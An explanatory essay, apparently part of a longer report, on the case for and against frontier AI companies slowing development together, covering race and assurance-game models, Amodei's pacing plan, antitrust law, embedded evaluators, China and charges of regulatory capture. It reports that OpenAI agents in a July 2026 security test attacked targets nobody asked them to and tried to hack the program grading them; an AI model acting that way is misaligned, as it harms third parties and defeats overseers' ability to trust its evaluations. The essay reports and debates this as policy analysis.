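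Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that extinction would be far worse than losing ten units. If a disaster means losing 100 units, building stops being the automatic choice at a risk of about 8%, which is within the 5–10% range she gives for the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. But the upper threshold stays at 90%, so someone who expects a rival to build still has a selfish reason to build too, unless disaster is almost certain. Grace's point about selfish motives is much stronger when each side has some assurance that the other will hold back.

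Grace also considers what happens if one developer's safety work helps another, which the formal race model in the previous section rules out. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival devotes everything to speed. A player who devotes everything to safety has no chance of winning, but half of that safety work also benefits the rival. This is still the player's best strategy, because a win by a partly safe rival is better than winning with unsafe AI. Grace doubts that her models are very good, and this result depends on the rival using the safety research.

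In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would increase the risk of war between great powers. The race would also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and would threaten liberal democracy. The same military advantage that tempts a government to join the race should therefore make it wary of racing, if it cares most about survival.

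Talk of a race can help start one when each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a company hears that its rivals are racing, it speeds up, which gives those rivals real evidence of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treat the race narrative as a risk in addition to the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. They acknowledge that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, including competition for scarce researchers and China's national ambitions.

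Ó hÉigeartaigh and others later traced how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that work, describes companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Andreessen used the idea to argue against safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This shows that the idea is useful to people who oppose restraint. Its effect on how fast anyone built AI is harder to show, because companies that talk about a race may already have commercial reasons to hurry.

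### How small changes could add up

Grace thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country must sign and will then be tempted to break. People often coordinate without any agreement. For instance, many people find Victorian clothes attractive, but hardly anyone wears them in the street because it would seem strange. If enough researchers came to disapprove of dangerous AI work, colleagues who were less worried might avoid it too, and funders and local lawmakers might follow.

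She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would slow development considerably, but admits she has little evidence for this. Even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion might change.

Geoengineering shows how much influence a few scientists can have, although Crutzen used his influence to end a taboo. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already built careers. Violations would also be harder to spot, because a data centre that trains AI may look much like one that updates a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction.

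### The race to the top

Amodei wants to use competition to spread caution. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and some researchers choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

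Recruitment could plausibly spread safety practices between AI companies because they compete for a limited pool of researchers, though the evidence is Amodei's own experience of recruiting. It probably works best for practices that rivals can adopt with little effort, such as an extra safety test. It would spread delays in training only if companies feared losing researchers more than falling behind competitors.

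Amodei says that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and is drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad deal because even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Grace has a related doubt about working at such companies to make them safer. She argues that if advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it, the good intentions of the people who switch it on make little difference, though she would still give a lot to be in the room with them.

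Amodei also says that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence, which makes the strategy a weaker reason to stay ahead.

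## The case for slowing down only together

In Grace's game, a player who faces a 50% chance of disaster does best by copying the other player. Several people who run frontier companies describe their own position similarly, saying they would slow capability work if they could trust their rivals to do the same. If that is true, companies could slow down without becoming less selfish, provided each had good enough evidence that the others would too.

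### The assurance game

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and each values the outcomes as follows:

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and puts the chance at 50%, expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races even though both companies would prefer to slow down together.

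Journalists more often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does (5 against 4 if the rival slows, 2 against 0 if it races). Even certainty that the rival will slow doesn't help, so the companies need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

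It is hard to tell from past behaviour whether AI companies would slow down if their rivals did, because companies that distrust each other race either way. The answer depends on how much a company expects to gain by racing while the others hold back. That gain will seem small to a chief executive who fears losing control of AI built in a hurry, and large to one who mainly expects a bigger market share.

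The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that they will all slow down. If one racing company is enough to spoil a slowdown, a company with three rivals must be two-thirds sure that all three will slow. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 87% likely to slow.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to a number in the calculation:

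| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that others will cooperate | *p* rises | Two thirds, as before |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | Both slowing pays 5, not 4 | One half |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Slowing alone pays 1, not 0 | One half |
| Low advantage | Exploiting the others' cooperation brings less | Racing alone pays 2, not 3 | One half |
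| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | Both racing pays 1, not 2 | One half |

Companies that cannot easily build trust can therefore work on the other four factors. For example, a company with steady revenue loses less by slowing alone, and a good plan for using the extra time makes slowing together more valuable. A serious accident, though unplanned, can also make racing together look worse.

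### How the idea became a proposal

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI raised the possibility that developers could collectively agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. That same year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI companies to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because no company could be confident the others would follow.

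Amodei (2026) suggests a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other executives agreed, they saw little benefit in slowing together at the time, and more trust would not have changed their decision.

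Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. He says recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Then, in July of that year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two of work on aligning AI with human intentions could now greatly reduce the danger.

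In June, Anthropic had already made its conditional offer to pause. It saw little value in pausing alone because it thought that would only change which company was in front. It also wanted any joint pause to specify what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide.

Amodei's September plan is more detailed and has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what others did.
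2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in strict order. In the second step, companies could limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

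The plan won support unusually quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published it at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and that an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that "the details need working through". Musk's support was a surprise because, although he had signed the 2023 letter, he had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls to slow down.

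Agreeing in public is easy, though, and Berkowitz notes that the companies still had to settle what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. This is a fair test of someone who promises to slow down regardless of what others do, but a poor test of someone who promises to slow down if others do, because a sincere person may refuse to go first, just as an insincere one would.

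Altman partly accepted the challenge. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says companies should not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. By then OpenAI was writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run would be safe, before RL runs that it expected to make its frontier models much more capable. He thought OpenAI would most clearly need government support for international coordination.

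### Standards for everyone

By November both companies wanted common rules. Amodei proposed US legislation based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

He presented Anthropic's delayed training run and its 14-day waiting period as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. In an assurance game, a law would do more than a promise, because a company would no longer have to guess whether its rivals meant to slow down and would only have to trust the government to enforce the law.

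Enforcement could still be weak. Zvi supports audited risk assessments but doubts anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't easily game. He accuses Anthropic of having written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This question is useful for anyone who promises to slow down if others do, because the answer would show whether they have reasons to keep going besides distrust of rivals.

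On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

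Altman and Brockman say OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of such a pause, which is the low-exposure factor in the table above.

Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI published its own perplexity scores to help establish a common measure. A limit on perplexity alone would still let companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, but Altman and Brockman propose using other evaluations alongside it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two don't say where the first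 limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, all of which a company would want to know when deciding how far to trust its rivals.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output.

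A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it could ban its members from competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

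The risk depends on how companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
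5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the scheme raises little legal concern. If they all sign a formal agreement, a court could find it illegal per se. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help prove that the companies made an illegal agreement.

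Companies have much more freedom to share safety information than to coordinate a slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to the exchange of cybersecurity information that US agencies approved in 2014. Discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development carries more antitrust risk. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timelines from companies that agree to slow down together.

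Legal uncertainty may deter even the safer kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing among the activities at risk. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite company lawyers' worries as a central reason they don't collaborate more. US agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They requested comments on new guidance on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center.

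### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He says in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that they are seeking barriers to protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made the same objection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

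Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). His department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Amodei had requested a much narrower waiver, for conversations, and even that met resistance from lawmakers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

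An exemption was still under debate in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One suggested that the Justice Department use its existing procedure for reviewing a company's plans in advance. Another pointed out that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

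European officials also had mixed reactions. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). A day later, the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

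On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the executives' public statements of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Agency guidance could not fully protect companies from such suits, because it governs how the agencies enforce the law, and courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

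Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a formal joint pause, but it gives a company little excuse for failing to slow down by itself or share safety findings. Congress could remove most of the obstacle by requiring developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Better evidence might help sooner. In an assurance game, each company needs to be confident about what the others will do, and evidence could provide that confidence without a signed agreement.

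### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to supply some of that evidence. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training processes. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Holland & Knight observes that embedding evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate, which makes it legally simpler than a joint limit.

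Evaluators with good access could probably confirm that a training run had not started, or that researchers were not yet using a new model for capability work. It would be harder to confirm that the company had delayed out of caution. Evaluators also cannot vouch for a company that has not given them access. Someone must still decide what to do with their findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that no institution has both the authority and the technical ability to judge when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

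Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can get enough access to estimate how fast a company is progressing, but METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the published report. Zvi calls the original commitments excellent but says neither company has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

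Secrecy need not prevent verification altogether. A rival mainly needs a short, credible statement, such as that a particular run has not begun, and this would reveal few trade secrets. But the statement is credible only if the evaluator can see all the computing power the company could use for the run. In 2023, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which would complement such statements. Large training runs need a lot of both, so tracking could provide some evidence about companies that do not admit evaluators, but little about smaller experiments or better methods.

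### The White House Accord

The US government endorsed part of this approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

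The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reported that month that Trump called it "morally binding". A company could have strong internal controls, an auditor and a diligent committee and still train models as fast as it liked. The accord may still make a later slowdown easier if the auditors produce evidence that rivals trust. Its main weakness here is that a company can stop cooperating with its auditor when other companies most need the information.

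### What to do about China

Even if US companies trusted each other completely, they would have no assurance that developers in China would slow down too. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as the US lead allows. If they slow any more than that, he argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

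The limit applies to the total time lost, so a gentle slowdown could last much longer than a full stop. Suppose US companies lead by six months and start taking 58 weeks to develop each generation of models instead of 52. They would lose about 1.2 months a year to a rival that kept to the old pace, so their lead would last almost five years, compared with six months if they stopped completely. This estimate is probably too optimistic if AI increasingly speeds up its own development, because a rival that did not slow down would then gain more each year.

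People who favour slowing down also disagree about how large and secure the US lead over China is. Zvi thinks it is larger than Amodei does, and he especially doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further after catching up. A company that is good at copying others may catch up and then have nobody to copy. In that case, the United States would lose its lead by slowing down, but China would not necessarily get far ahead.

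The United States can also try to slow Chinese developers directly. Amodei wants it to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. The controls could protect the US lead, leaving more time for careful work. But they might also make China less willing to cooperate, because Chinese developers could see a joint slowdown as another way to hold them back.

Chinese developers showed little sign in September of wanting to slow down. Berkowitz wrote that "No one in China is having the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment." Later that month, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks that Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel could stop one side from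 mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal how fast either side was training new models.

How much China matters therefore depends on how much restraint a company has in mind. The joint pause Anthropic described in June requires developers in several countries to take part. The pacing Amodei proposed in September could begin among US companies alone, as long as they do not use up their lead.

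## The case against slowing, and doubts about those who announce it

Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development drew contradictory objections. Some critics think slowing capability work would do harm. Others suspect that leading companies are using the danger to protect themselves from competitors. The AI Futures Project takes the danger seriously and thinks the proposed steps are far too small.

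### How slowing could do harm

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, and a slowdown delays this by one year. By a rough calculation, the slowdown still saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who finds such a disaster plausible would consider that a small reduction, but someone who puts the chance at practically zero would conclude that no slowdown could achieve it.

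Yann LeCun puts the chance that superintelligence will wipe out humanity at practically zero. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In a 2023 interview, JoongAng Ilbo's *AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다"…'딥러닝 아버지' 반기*, he said he had never believed for a second that this would happen. He accepted regulation of consumer products but not of the technology itself. He argued that researchers had to do more AI research to learn how to make AI safer, so delay would only make things worse. Aircraft became safe this way, through decades of trial and correction.

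The comparison with aviation applies only to accidents that people can recover and learn from, and the dispute is over whether AI could cause one too large for that. The comparison also doesn't clearly favour speed, since engineers need time to investigate a crash before they build the next aircraft.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not change LeCun's mind. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents are "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what OpenAI asked, and he blames badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. Amodei disagrees about what the agents did. He says they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Even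 if LeCun is right about the cause, better sandboxes take time to build, and Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents, which is a reason to slow down until leading companies can prevent such failures.

LeCun and Amodei agree that safety researchers need capable models to study. Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because researchers did not yet have such models. He now calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so a company could use extra time to study the models it has before it builds stronger ones. He does not say how capable a model must be to justify stopping to study it, and someone who wanted to continue could always argue that the next model will teach more. His case is stronger than it was in 2023 mainly because models now misbehave seriously during companies' own tests.

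Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects more to coordinating a slowdown than to slowing itself. In a post of 15 September 2026, he wrote that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he expects trustworthy models to sell better because people won't want agents that ignore their instructions. He also says Meta has committed to spending most of its computing power on serving people instead of on recursive self-improvement. Keeping that commitment could slow capability work more than many of the pauses he considers unnecessary.

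Companies have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent harm when it falls on their own customers. Liability also gives them a reason to protect outsiders, but it often takes effect late. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) notes that Meta had just agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. A settlement that large gives any company a reason to be careful, but it came after the alleged harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

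The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Zuckerberg also worries about a few companies controlling the most powerful AI, and that this concerns him more than wide access does. This is a good objection to a company that withholds a model from the public but keeps using it internally. It is a weaker objection to a company that delays training, because that company doesn't have the stronger model either.

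Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, sees safety as an engineering problem that doesn't require new laws or a slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) also reports that he thinks companies should not release products unless they are confident the products are safe. His advice on development itself was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

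President Trump's main argument is that a slowdown would help China, as Dünya's *Yapay zekâya fren çağrılarına Güney Kore'den yanıt* reports. He also dismissed the safety concerns as "a hoax" in a phone call with Huang, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, is less dismissive. He argues that a country that is already ahead can adjust its pace but one that is catching up cannot, and he also wants safety work to advance alongside the technology. His statement suggests that countries behind the frontier would use a slowdown by the leaders to catch up. Whether that makes AI more dangerous depends on how careful those countries are.

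### The charge of self-interest

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

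Sacks expanded on the charge when he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down in September 2026. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies "have a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and need nobody's permission. He objected to their asking for an antitrust exemption, an approval process and evaluators to police competitors who are further behind. He also thought slowing down would be "simply good business" after the Hugging Face attack, because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to huge claims.

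Inspection could shut out rivals because much of its cost is fixed. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit and a start-up cannot. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. At $200 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and twice the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most start-ups but not a challenger about to catch up. That challenger must already be able to pay for a frontier training run, so inspection is probably a smaller barrier than the price of chips.

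Critics also question the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as a model. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties don't show that METR's findings are biased, but they would give a competitor of Anthropic good reason to want a different inspector. The "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" that Zuckerberg called for would partly solve this problem.

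Suspicion of the companies is not confined to the American right. In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists several ways in which leading companies could profit from a slowdown:

- It could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban artificial superintelligence.
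- Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals.
- The companies could recover some of what they have spent on existing models.
- They would have a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving.

The last motive fits Anthropic poorly, since METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the other motives are harder to rule out.

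A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release also tells everyone how powerful the model is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, traces such warnings back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, and notes that the 2026 warnings repeatedly appeared close to product launches and financing events. The blog's author admits that this does not prove anyone timed them deliberately. Such events were so frequent that the warnings would probably have appeared close to one anyway. Between Amodei's two essays on pacing, published on 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic released models on two dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. About 86% of the days in that period were within eleven days of one of these events.

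LeCun doubts that fear sells. He calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and attributes them to Amodei being "deluded". His account is hard to reconcile with Sacks' view that Anthropic is running a sophisticated strategy.

Tech Trenches has better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, as Politico reported in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules. In November Amodei publicly proposed something stricter, an agency that could block models and a federal law that left states free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its position in those six weeks, since soon after the leak one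 of its policy staff had promised to revise the part about state rules. Even so, the company had lobbied for weaker rules than it later proposed in public.

### Telling caution from self-interest

The companies respond that they accept real losses and ask outsiders to inspect them. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It also disclosed the delay to its next training run, and because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that something changed. Amodei has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

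Accepting a cost doesn't prove good faith, because companies often spend money now to gain an advantage later. But a benefit to the company doesn't prove bad faith either. If Sacks is right that slowing down is good business, companies are more likely to keep doing it. The two readings can only be told apart where caution and self-interest would lead a company to act differently:

| Situation | A cautious company | A self-interested company | Evidence so far |
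|---|---|---|---|
| Congress grants no law or exemption | Keeps slowing down | Returns to full speed | OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training without either |
| A safety concern affects a product that would sell | Delays the product | Delays only work that customers can't see | Anthropic held back its Mythos model for months and is holding back some newer ones, but released others in September and November |
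| It drafts a bill in private | Asks for what it proposes in public | Asks for less | Anthropic's draft was milder than Amodei's later proposal |
| An evaluator has sensitive findings | Removes only what is dangerous to publish | Also removes what is embarrassing | METR published its report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

This evidence is mixed, and some of it could be much stronger. For example, an evaluator could log every job that uses a new Anthropic model during its 14-day waiting period and publish the results. Tech Trenches found no sign in Amodei's essay that anyone does this. An evaluator chosen by the government would be even more convincing.

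The companies' attitude to product liability would be another useful test. Sacks prefers it to an approval process, and Townhall criticizes Amodei's September essay for not mentioning it. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it burdens a small company less than a fixed audit fee would. It would be hard to accuse a leading company of regulatory capture if it supported strict liability for itself. Europe's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

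### Why the steps may be far too small

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more worried about the size of Anthropic's steps than about its motives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes several of Amodei's proposals, including embedded evaluators and mandatory testing, and estimates how much time the delays would gain.

According to his group's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and prevents companies from using their best one to build its successor during the wait. If companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation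 of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60–90 day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay these milestones by about 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively.

These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A delay can also do more than gain time. Anthropic said it postponed its run partly to protect its model weights from theft, and better security would be worth having even if the delay put off dangerous capabilities by only days.

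Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even if AI helps with the research. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He proposes the following order:

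1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If that fails and the Chinese government is determined to race, resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

This plan accounts for the possibility of failure, but its opening pause uses up the American lead. If negotiations last longer than the lead, the United States will be behind when it resumes. China would also have a reason to prolong the talks unless it feared the technology itself. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. Trump opposed a slowdown, so the US government was unlikely to propose one soon.

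Lifland would also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, instead of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about when to use that power. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, although limiting it would hold back harmless research too.

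People in this debate disagree about how dangerous AI is, but also about five questions that the record can help answer. Can scientists' restraint in fields such as nuclear physics and biology carry over to companies competing for customers? Does withholding a paper or a model slow anyone down, or do others soon produce the same thing? Do companies keep their promises to stop when stopping becomes expensive? How much does a company lose if it holds back while its rivals keep going? Can worried staff change what their company does?

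## Nuclear physicists who tried to limit their own work

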